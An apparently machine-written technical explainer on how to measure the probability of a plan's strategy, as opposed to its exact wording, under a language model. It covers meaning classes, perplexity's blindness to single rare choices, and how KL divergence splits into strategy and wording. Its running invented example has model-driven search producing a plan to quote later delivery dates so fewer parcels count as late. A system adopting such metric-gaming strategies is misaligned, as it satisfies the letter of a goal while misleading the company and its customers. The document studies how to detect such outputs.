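# Measuring how probable a plan's strategy is under a language model by grouping samples that mean the same

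## Why an idea and its wording have different probabilities

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots produce their replies by drawing from those probabilities. The model gives a probability to each exact wording of a plan, but the same plan can be worded in countless ways, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers estimate the sum by drawing many outputs and grouping those that mean the same. The best-known use of this technique is semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. It is much less settled whether the technique can also identify a plan that reads like any other but that the model would almost never have produced.

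### How a language model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list of some tens of thousands. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. Sampling means picking one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating until a special end-of-text token comes up. If $x$ is the prompt and $s$ is a text made of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

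$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The calculation is harder for units other than tokens. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) showed that many recent linguistic studies had miscalculated even the probability of a single word, because words and tokens do not correspond one to one.

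Most systems also have a temperature setting, $T$, which changes the probabilities before each draw by raising every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. At $T = 0.5$, a choice between two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2 becomes one at about 0.94 and 0.06, so low temperatures make the output more predictable. A text's probability therefore depends on the temperature as well as on the model and the prompt.

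The base model is the fixed language model under which we measure a strategy's probability, whether or not the model has had further training. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a model that has not yet been tuned to follow instructions. We call such a model "untuned".

### The courier's late parcels

An invented example shows why someone would want to know the probability of a plan. A courier company asks a model how to reduce its late deliveries. A single sample will probably suggest better routes or more drivers at busy hours. Suppose the company instead uses search, meaning any procedure that draws many candidates from a model, scores them, and keeps or builds on the best. Each plan's score is the predicted number of late parcels. Search returns a fluent 400-token plan to quote customers later delivery dates, so that fewer parcels count as late even though none arrives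 sooner.

Wang, Cassano and colleagues had models search over candidate plans in natural language because plain repeated sampling kept producing highly similar wrong answers. Yudkowsky had already raised a worry about where such a search could end up. In *Edge instantiation* (2016), he hypothesized that for most goals one could write down for an advanced agent, the best-scoring solution lies at a "weird extreme" of the possible solutions and may not be what anyone meant by the goal. The courier plan is a mild case. It meets the stated goal exactly as written and reads like ordinary business advice.

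One view is that plans sampled from a model trained to imitate human writing stay ordinary, because the model mostly proposes what people would propose. The opposing view is that selection undoes this, because a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring plan out of thousands will keep an odd one whenever it scores best. If the second view is right about the courier, the base model should hardly ever produce the later-dates plan without search. One can try to measure that probability, though a low value would not by itself make the plan dangerous.

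### Why every long text is improbable

The obvious first attempt is to compute $P(s \mid x)$ for the plan that search returned. It fails, and the reason is length.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Because probabilities multiply, surprisals add. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, and it is low for fluent, expected text. Suppose the invented courier plan averages 0.6 nats per token. The text is then very predictable, with a perplexity of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.82, equivalent to a choice at each step between slightly fewer than two equally likely tokens. Over 400 tokens, the surprisal still adds up to 240 nats, so the probability of its exact wording is $e^{-240}$, or about $10^{-104}$.

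An ordinary plan of the same length and fluency, such as one for adding drivers before Christmas, also has a probability of $10^{-104}$. Padding it to 800 tokens at the same fluency lowers that probability to about $10^{-208}$ without changing the idea.

The 0.6 is invented, but it is within the range researchers have measured. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the effective number of choices per token, which they call the branching factor. On science and engineering questions at temperature 0.6, six models had between 1.23 and 1.35 effective choices. On story writing at temperature 1, an untuned model had 4.05, and training on example responses followed by training on human preferences reduced this to 2.17. For a typical text of 400 tokens, 1.23 choices per token gives a probability near $10^{-36}$, and 4.05 gives one near $10^{-243}$. Both are too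 small for anyone to expect the same text twice.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that in a long text sampled from a model, the average surprisal per token is almost certainly close to the average entropy of the model's token choices, where entropy is the surprisal expected before each draw. So a long sampled text is improbable, and one can predict roughly how improbable from how open the choices were along the way. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B gave roughly 99% probability to each successive token of a memorised excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, and calculated that a random draw would still depart from the excerpt after only about 100 tokens. At 99% per token, the chance of getting 400 tokens exactly right is under 2%.

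So the figure of $10^{-104}$ carries almost no information about the courier plan, because any fluent text of that length would have a similar probability.

### From texts to meaning classes

To get at the idea, one needs a rule for which texts count as the same. A meaning class is the set of all texts counted as saying the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a class $c$ as the probability that the model produces any text in it:

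$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the answer Paris has probability 0.9, although no single wording has a probability above 0.5.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) write the rule as a function that takes a prompt and a text and returns a class number. The prompt is necessary because the word "Paris" makes no claim without a question. The function puts each text in exactly one class, so no probability is counted twice and the class probabilities add up to one. Texts that fit no other class still need a class, and *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gives them a leftover category. With the courier prompt, refusals and requests for more detail could go there.

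The function that sorts samples into classes can be any rule. One rule might put every plan that changes quoted dates into a single class, while another might separate a one-day shift from a one-week shift, and the two would give different probabilities from the same model. For plans, the classes of interest are strategies, where a strategy is the way a plan reaches its goal, whatever its wording or minor details.

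Class probabilities seem to be more than a formal construction, at least for short answers. Models aren't trained to get them right, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that untuned models answering factual questions directly are well calibrated at the level of meaning. When the most likely class has probability 70%, it is the right answer about 70% of the time. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this pattern, as did having the model reason step by step before answering. A plan is closer to step-by-step reasoning than to a one-word answer, so the result may not carry over to plans. Calibration also depends on whether answers are correct, so a class probability can accurately describe what a model tends to write without being calibrated.

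Summing over wordings could raise an idea's probability enough to cancel the effect of length. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (2018) describes a set of hand-built networks of English translations, each holding up to hundreds of thousands of versions of a single sentence. Suppose the invented courier plan has 20 sentences of 20 tokens each, and each sentence can be worded independently in 100,000 ways. The plan then has $10^{100}$ versions. If each had probability $10^{-104}$, the class would have probability $10^{-4}$, or one sample in ten thousand. Real wordings differ hugely in probability and do not combine freely, so this example only illustrates scale.

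Metaphors about time show how one idea can appear in many wordings. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models and had another model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of a larger pool of responses from the original team. The weaver was not a clear second group in the new responses. It appeared in only 13.6% of them, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and 23 other comparisons appeared in fewer than seven responses each. These percentages pool many models, and some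 responses offered several metaphors, so 80.5% is not the class probability under any one model. But the distribution has the shape one would expect of class probabilities, with most of the probability on one idea phrased in many ways, followed by a long tail of rare ideas. If the later-dates plan is as unusual as feared, it belongs in such a tail.

### What one text can prove about its class

The two probabilities obey a simple inequality. Pick any text $s$ in the class $c$ and split the sum:

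$$P(c \mid x) = P(s \mid x) + \sum_{s' \in c,\ s' \neq s} P(s' \mid x) \;\geq\; P(s \mid x)$$

The remaining terms are probabilities, so none of them is negative, and the class is at least as probable as any text in it.

A tiny text probability therefore never proves a tiny class probability. The courier plan's probability of $10^{-104}$ is only a lower bound on the probability of its strategy, which could appear in half of all samples or in one out of a trillion. Adding up known wordings by hand barely helps, since a thousand more, each equally probable, would raise the bound only to about $10^{-101}$.

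A text can't be more probable than the class it belongs to, so if the class has probability below one in a million, so does every text in it, however smooth the prose. Low perplexity doesn't show that the class is probable, since a perplexity of 1.82 over 400 tokens is compatible with a class probability of one in a thousand or one in $10^{30}$. To show that search found something the base model would almost never propose, we need an upper bound on the class probability, which no calculation on a single text can provide.

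### Surface form competition

Researchers ran into this problem in multiple-choice tests well before anyone considered it for plans. These tests commonly compute the probability a language model gives each listed answer and take the highest. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that a listed answer shares its probability with every other way of saying the same thing, as "computer" does with "PC". One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may well favour the right idea but put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not on the list. Even a small difference in wording can change the probability considerably. Asked why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first roughly 55 times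 as probable if the logarithms are natural.

Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability given the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, so that a rare wording no longer counts against an answer. The corrected score won or tied on 62.5% to about 87% of datasets, depending on the model size. This is good evidence that raw text probability is a poor guide to which answer a model favours, but weaker evidence that competing wordings were to blame. As a check, they reversed the questions of one dataset so that the model scored the same sentence under every option, which removes the competition. Raw probability then did better at four of the eight model sizes, worse at three and the same at one.

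Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, define a more direct measure of the competition between wordings. For each answer, they subtract the probability of the listed wording from the probability of the answer's whole class, then sum the differences. This sum cannot exceed the probability that falls outside the list. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, then 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", that answer's total would be only 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath".

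Showing the model the answer list, along with one or two solved examples, moved most of the probability onto the listed wordings. With two solved examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. But accuracy did not reliably rise with the probability on the listed answers. On a broad set of exam questions, the rank correlation between the two ran from −0.84 for the GPT-3 model curie to 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model. A prompt that gets a model to use the expected wording may also disturb which idea it favours, so prompting a model into a standard format before measuring how probable its plans are calls for caution.

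Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that computing the class probability exactly requires knowing every member of the class, which is rarely possible. A list of a dozen synonyms for "bathtub" could capture much of that probability, but nobody could list enough wordings of a 400-token plan to quote later delivery dates, so its class probability has to be estimated by sampling.

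## How a fluent plan can rest on an improbable choice

Writing a 400-token plan takes 400 choices, most of which finish words, keep the grammar correct or fill in details and have little to do with strategy. A plan can therefore read smoothly even if the base model would almost never have made one of those choices. The token probabilities reflect such a choice, but it barely affects perplexity, the usual summary of them.

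### One rare choice in 400 tokens

At 0.6 nats per token, an ordinary plan in the invented courier example costs 240 nats and has a perplexity of about 1.82. Suppose the later-dates plan costs the same, plus one early choice with a probability of one in a million, at the point where the text turns from moving the parcels to moving the promised dates. That choice adds $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8 nats, and the perplexity becomes

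$$\exp\left(\frac{240 + 13.8}{400}\right) \approx 1.89$$

So a millionfold difference in probability raises perplexity by 3.5%. In general, an extra choice of probability $p$ multiplies the perplexity of an $n$-token text by $p^{-1/n}$, which gets closer to 1 as the text gets longer. The table applies this formula to invented plans that would have a perplexity of 1.82 without the extra choice.

| Length of plan | One choice at 1 in a thousand | At 1 in a million | At 1 in a trillion |
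|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 2.17 | 2.57 | 3.64 |
| 400 tokens | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| 4,000 tokens | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

Ordinary plans probably differ from one another by more than this. If the surprisal of single tokens varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat (also an invented figure), the total over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 20 nats. About two thirds of ordinary plans then have perplexities between 1.73 and 1.92, a range that includes the plan with the rare choice. On the same assumptions, the choice would add more than two standard deviations only in a text shorter than about 48 tokens. Total surprisal doesn't reveal the choice either, because 23 more tokens of ordinary prose, roughly one sentence, would also add 13.8 nats.

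Perplexity also doesn't show whether the strategy is rare or just the wording. If a plan can reach the later-dates strategy only at that point and at those odds, the class probability is at most one in a million. If the 13.8 nats came from an odd adjective instead, the strategy could be common, and the perplexity would still be 1.89.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a related result for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model of a common type copies every prefix of some infinite string correctly and with certainty, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly with perplexity arbitrarily close to that of perfect prediction. Perplexity depends on the average surprisal per digit, so the finite surprisal at a missed digit adds less to it as the string gets longer. Their result concerns correctness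 rather than strategy, but averaging can hide an improbable choice in a plan in the same way.

Some research on reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, has inferred more from perplexity than this arithmetic justifies. For each of two competition problems, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its trained version. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities matching the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. The researchers inferred that the base model was highly likely to generate such answers. Low perplexity alone can't support that inference, although they also have evidence from repeated sampling, which doesn't depend on perplexity.

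Training can make the problem worse. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that the perplexity of models' answers under the base model keeps falling as training goes on. A drop from 0.6 to 0.5 nats per token lowers the total negative log-probability of a 400-token answer by 40 nats, almost enough to offset three one-in-a-million choices.

### Why the later text looks expected

For every token after the rare choice, the model takes that choice as given. Splitting the invented plan at that choice gives

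$$P(\text{plan} \mid x) = P(\text{opening} \mid x)\; P(\text{choice} \mid x, \text{opening})\; P(\text{rest} \mid x, \text{opening}, \text{choice})$$

The rare decision affects only the middle factor. Once the text proposes quoting later dates, the next sentences naturally discuss how many days to add and how to word the notice to customers. The same sentences would be very surprising in a plan about drivers. A reader who starts halfway through the plan won't notice anything odd, and a calculation dominated by the second half won't reveal the rare decision.

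In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how much a single token can change a model's final answer. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer, went back to each position, swapped in each reasonably probable alternative token, and had the model finish the text many times. A second model then extracted the final answers. On one factual question, the correct name, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely answer until token 34, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong name, Mia Sara. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome were punctuation marks. They also point out that the last few tokens of an answer are nearly certain given the text before them, so a model's confidence in its final words is little help in detecting whether an earlier token changed the answer. They tried only reasonably probable alternatives, so they didn't measure how often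 a very improbable token has such an effect.

### Inspecting surprisal position by position

Anyone with access to the token probabilities can list the surprisal of every token instead of averaging. The rare choice in the courier plan has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, 23 times the average, and would stand out on a plot. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses such spikes to study ambiguous sentences. It uses the perplexity of a single token, which is one divided by the token's probability. This perplexity would be a million for the courier plan's rare choice, compared with about two for a typical token.

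A spike marks a token worth checking, but the cause may only be an unusual surname. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes a direct test in which one substitutes another token, lets the model continue, and sees whether the outcome changes. In the courier case, one would replace the surprising token with the base model's usual one and generate, say, 100 continuations. If nearly all of them become plans for more drivers, the token affected the strategy, but if they still lead to later dates, it affected only the wording.

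*Reasoning Pattern Matters* selects the positions to test by their entropy, which would be a poor way to find rare choices. Entropy is high where several tokens are plausible, and each of four equally likely tokens has a surprisal of only 1.39 nats. A one-in-a-million token can occur where the model gives another token a probability of 99.99% and the entropy is close to zero.

Much recent work on decisive tokens looks for high entropy, so it mostly concerns choices among ordinary options. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning from the model Qwen3-8B. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats. The high-entropy tokens included words such as "however" and "suppose", and lowering the temperature at those positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it everywhere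 else. This is decent evidence that some of these tokens are turning points. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning function. Many of the rest only varied the phrasing or the details of a calculation.

Looking at single positions doesn't work when the improbability is spread over many steps. Twenty choices, each with a probability of one half, have a joint probability of about one in a million, yet each has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, barely more than the average token. The courier plan might begin with keeping customers informed, move on to managing their expectations, then to the accuracy of quoted dates, and finally to leaving a margin. Each step is reasonable, but few drafts would take all of them.

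A surprisal spike at one token may also make a strategy look far rarer than it is when many openings lead to that strategy. The token's surprisal reflects only one opening, whereas the class probability is the sum over all of them. If a thousand separate openings led to the later-dates strategy, each with a probability of one in a million, the class would have a probability of one in a thousand. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) encountered something similar in *Thought Branches* when they removed sentences from models' written reasoning and resampled what followed. The removed content could reappear later, so they counted how many resamplings it took to get rid of it. Statements about the plan were especially hard to remove.

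### Replacing 4% of the tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far a few choices can redirect a long text. The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, an untuned model, and a version that the team had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. At each step, both models received the same text. If their most probable next tokens differed, the procedure used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

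The test set was 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with 16 attempts at each. The base model answered correctly in 10.0% of attempts, the trained model in 19.3%, and the mixture in 18.4%. The mixture therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%), although only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model. Its answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

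Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough on its own to raise its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. That share is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I", also a common opening for the trained model, gave only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

Accuracy depended more on the later replacements than on the opening, and it also depended on which tokens were used. When Zhang and colleagues kept "Alright" but used the base model's top token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Using fixed rules to insert "Wait", a word the trained model used often, lowered accuracy below the base model's.

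These results do not show that the solutions used rare strategies. Zhang and colleagues did not group solutions by strategy or estimate how often the base model would use each one, and they write that their findings do not establish that training creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model. A disagreement means only that the trained model's token was not the base model's most probable token, and the second most probable token can have a probability of almost one half.

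Other studies suggest that such tokens are usually quite probable. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models and found that the trained model's preferred token differed from the base model's at 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's preferred token ranked about second in the base model on average. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of all positions.

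Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, looked only at positions where the base and trained models' probabilities differed substantially. Even there, under the more exploratory of two training methods, only about 5% of the trained model's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01. Accuracy rose gradually as they inserted more of the trained model's tokens into the base model's text, with no sharp threshold. This is more consistent with many modest choices adding up than with one improbable choice, though Meng and colleagues note that the rare cases where training promotes an improbable token may still be important.

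"A few choices" can also mean many tokens, since 4% of an answer from Zhang and colleagues' mixture is about 250 tokens. If each had a probability of 30% under the base model (an invented figure), their joint probability would be about $10^{-131}$. Most of that improbability may have nothing to do with strategy. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements in successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, and 74.7% were ordinary changes of content words, such as paraphrases.

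### Divergence over texts and over strategies

The same mixing of wording and strategy affects the standard measure of how far one model has moved from another. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, here the base model's distribution $Q$ and the distribution $P$ of texts that come out of search or further training:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{s} P(s) \ln \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

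The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average extra surprisal of texts drawn from $P$ when scored with $Q$'s probabilities instead of $P$'s own. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the base model ($Q$) proposes adding drivers 90% of the time and setting later dates 10% of the time, while search ($P$) returns each half the time. The divergence is then $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 nats.

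The figure is usually much larger over texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that the divergence between two models' texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so it grows with length. A difference of 0.05 nats per token would be hard to notice in a sentence, but it adds up to 20 nats over 400 tokens.

To separate strategy from wording, write the probability of a text $s$ as the probability of its strategy $c$ times the probability of that wording given the strategy, $P(s) = P(c)\,P(s \mid c)$, and do the same for $Q$. The logarithm of the ratio then splits into a part for the strategy and a part for the wording. Averaging over texts drawn from $P$ gives

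$$D_{\text{texts}} = D_{\text{strategies}} + \sum_{c} P(c)\, D\big(P(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, use this decomposition for software agents, where differently written commands can carry out the same action. The last term is an average of divergences, which are never negative, so the divergence over texts is at least as large as the one over strategies. This is a case of the data processing inequality, stated in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026). Applying the same function to the outputs of two distributions never increases the divergence between them, and here the function assigns each text to its strategy.

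Suppose search on the invented courier problem always returns the same later-dates text, whose surprisal is 253.8 nats. The divergence over texts is then 253.8 nats, however common the strategy is. If the base model uses the strategy once in a million samples, strategy accounts for 13.8 nats and wording for 240. If it uses the strategy half the time, strategy accounts for 0.7 nats and wording for 253.1. Even a large drift can come from wording alone. For example, a model trained to open every plan with a greeting that the base model uses once in a million samples has moved by 13.8 nats, even if it proposes each strategy as often as before.

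A small divergence between two models' texts is more informative than a large one because it puts a tighter limit on how much their strategies can diverge. If the texts diverge by only 2 nats, the strategies diverge by at most 2 nats, which is why a penalty on divergence during training has some appeal as a safeguard. But the total divergence is rarely that small for long texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the text-level divergence to limit how much two models can differ in the similarity of their samples, and the limit is informative only when the total is below one nat. For a 400-token plan, that is an average of 0.0025 nats per token. Token probabilities are enough to estimate the total, but dividing it between strategy and wording requires the class probabilities.

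## Fix the model, prompt and procedure that the probability refers to

A strategy has a probability under a language model only relative to a reference distribution, meaning the exact model, prompt, sampling settings and procedure used. Suppose two people measure how often a model produces the invented later-dates plan. The first gives the model only the courier's task. The second gives it the last prompt from the search, which already contains a half-finished version of the idea. The first might get one in a million and the second one in three, and both could be right.

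### Untuned or instruction-tuned

An untuned model continues text much as its training data would, so it is suited to estimating whether people would write such a plan. For estimating what the product would have proposed without search, an instruction-tuned model is suitable because it is closer to what a company would use.

A model's outputs can vary much less in meaning after tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with published intermediate training stages. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and used numerical representations of the texts to measure how much their meanings differed. Two versions that had gone through example responses, preference training and reinforcement learning kept 38% and 34% of the untuned model's diversity. Versions with reinforcement learning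 alone kept 93%. The outputs lost diversity in meaning rather than wording. On story writing, one tuned version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

These are average distances, not class probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether tuning makes a particular rare strategy rarer. They do suggest that the choice of model affects strategies more than a glance at the wording would indicate. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that size matters too, with larger models less diverse than smaller ones, but only among tuned models.

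For the courier, the natural choice is the model that the search sampled from. Using any other model would mix the effect of search with the effect of training. An untuned model might also continue the request with another customer's complaint instead of answering it. Adding a few words to get a plan started can also change the probabilities being measured. Yang and colleagues found that a short opening in the style of a tuned model sharply reduced an untuned model's effective number of choices per token. Tuning itself reduced that number most at the start of the output, in some cases from 12 to 1.2, and the start is where a plan often commits to its strategy.

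### The task alone or the search's prompt

A search prompt often contains advice. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested the effect of such advice on ShinkaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to raise a score. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The system's default prompt states the best known result and includes advice such as where to put the larger circles. With that prompt, all three runs reached the result that the system's developers had reported. With a prompt that contained little beyond the task, one run in three did.

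Three runs per prompt are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the same thing could easily happen in the courier example. If the search prompt includes the sentence "consider how the company measures lateness", the later-dates strategy may be common in single samples, in which case selection explains little of why the search found it. Measuring how probable the strategy is in a single fresh attempt under each prompt separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of selection.

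### Temperature and truncation

Lower temperatures make rare choices much rarer. If one token has nearly all the probability and another has one in a million, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the second to about one in a trillion.

You can't convert a class's probability from one temperature to another without knowing how that probability is divided among the token sequences in the class. Suppose that at temperature 1, one strategy has a single opening token with probability one in a thousand, another has a thousand possible opening tokens with probability one in a million each, and an ordinary opening token has almost all the rest. Both strategies then have a probability of one in a thousand. At temperature 0.5, the first drops to about one in a million and the second to about one in a billion.

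Converting the probabilities of whole texts doesn't work either. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proved that lowering the temperature is different from raising each complete text's probability to a power and rescaling, because temperature acts on one token at a time. In an example from *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, lowering the temperature makes the first token that is more probable on its own more likely, while raising whole-text probabilities to a power favours the token that leads to a single very probable ending.

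Truncation is more drastic, because it removes tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. If $A_i$ is the set kept at position $i$, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) writes the probability of a text under the truncated sampler as

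$$Q(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}), \qquad q(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\sum_{v \in A_i} P(v \mid x, s_{<i})} & \text{if } s_i \in A_i \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. A single removed token makes the whole product zero. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would almost certainly remove the courier plan's one-in-a-million choice. Someone could then draw a billion plans without seeing that text, and the zero would come from the sampler's settings.

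Truncation also excludes tokens that people use in ordinary prose. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often five open models' samplers would have excluded the token that a human writer used. Keeping the top 50 tokens excluded 8.1% of these tokens, top-p at 0.9 excluded 8.0%, and top-p at 0.95 excluded 3.9%. If a sampler excluded each token independently with probability 8%, the chance that it could produce a given 400-token human text word for word would be about 3 in $10^{15}$. They caution that exclusions may depend on one another, so this is only a rough illustration. Still, the sampler would be unable to reproduce almost any human-written plan of that length exactly, including a plan to hire drivers. It may still be able to express the same strategy in other words. The strategy's class probability becomes exactly zero only if every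 wording of it contains a removed token.

The two settings also interact, because samplers usually apply temperature first and top-p second (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and top-p is 0.9, the sampler keeps the first two at temperature 1, and the second has a probability of 0.16 after rescaling. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.96 before top-p is applied, so the sampler keeps only that token and the second token's probability falls to zero.

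To measure rare strategies, one should sample at temperature 1 with truncation switched off. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that temperature alone removes no tokens, but software defaults may still truncate. To measure what a deployed product would do, one should use the product's own settings, even if they reduce a strategy's probability to zero. Published diversity figures usually come from sampling with some truncation. Yang and colleagues used top-p 0.9 in their main experiments, and Karouzos and colleagues used top-p 0.95 with temperature 0.6, so neither set of results covers the far tail, where the later-dates plan might be.

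### Length and reasoning

A length limit can change the measured probability by cutting plans off before they reach their main idea. The reference distribution should have the same limit as the search, or one loose enough that it rarely cuts plans off.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. For these, the probability of a strategy is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might have produced:

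$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, r)$$

Each sample needs fresh reasoning. If someone keeps the reasoning that led to the later-dates plan and resamples only the plan, nearly every sample will use later dates. Yang and colleagues found that text usually becomes more predictable as a model generates more of it, so plans sampled after the same long reasoning may vary little.

Turning off the reasoning saves money but can make the answers less accurate. When Karouzos and colleagues gave the model an empty reasoning section, the variety of its final answers hardly changed on most tasks, but its accuracy fell by 8% on a test of following instructions and by 32% on geometry problems. So two procedures can produce equally varied answers and still be quite different. The same model might take into account that lateness depends on the quoted date when it has a large reasoning budget,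 but almost never do so when it answers at once.

### When earlier attempts are in the prompt

The hardest choice arises when a search runs for several rounds. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs this way. Its prompts contain programs from earlier rounds, their scores and a request for changes. One example prompt contains a program with an average score of 0.513, then the current program, with 0.624, and a request for a new idea to improve it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists much the same ingredients for such prompts.

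In the invented courier search, the last prompt might contain a plan to quote wide delivery windows, its predicted number of late parcels, and a request to do better. Quoting later dates is a small change from that plan, so the strategy could be likely given this prompt and extremely unlikely given the task alone. There are at least three reasonable ways to define the strategy's probability.

One fresh attempt starts from the task prompt, without any earlier plans or scores. The strategy's probability in such an attempt measures how likely the model is to propose it unaided, which is what people usually mean when they say a model would almost never propose something.

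Another yardstick is the same loop with random selection. The instructions and the numbers of rounds and candidates stay the same, but the plans that go into each new prompt, and the final plan, are chosen at random. This shows whether selection by score led to the strategy or whether repeated revision would have led to it anyway. For example, an instruction to "propose something different from the plans above" could push a model towards odd strategies even without selection by score. Gideoni and colleagues use a baseline close to this yardstick, picking earlier programs at random from those that ran successfully. *CodeEvolve* (2025) has a control closer to fresh attempts, which keeps repeating the initial prompt.

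If the prompt in the random loop includes scores, the model may still build on the better plan, which reintroduces selection. Shuffling the scores prevents this and keeps the prompt's format. Deleting them also works but changes the format.

Of the three, the probability of the last step given its context takes the least compute to measure. One samples many times from the exact final prompt to see whether the last step was unusual given what the model had just read. *GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) does something similar for agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns. It holds the history fixed, samples the next turn several times and merges steps that mean the same, to predict which runs will fail. For a search, repeating the measurement at every round would show when the plan became unusual. Measuring only the last round can be badly misleading. If the previous plan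 already quoted later dates and the last round only tidied the prose, the strategy's probability given that prompt is close to one.

### What one round of selection can find

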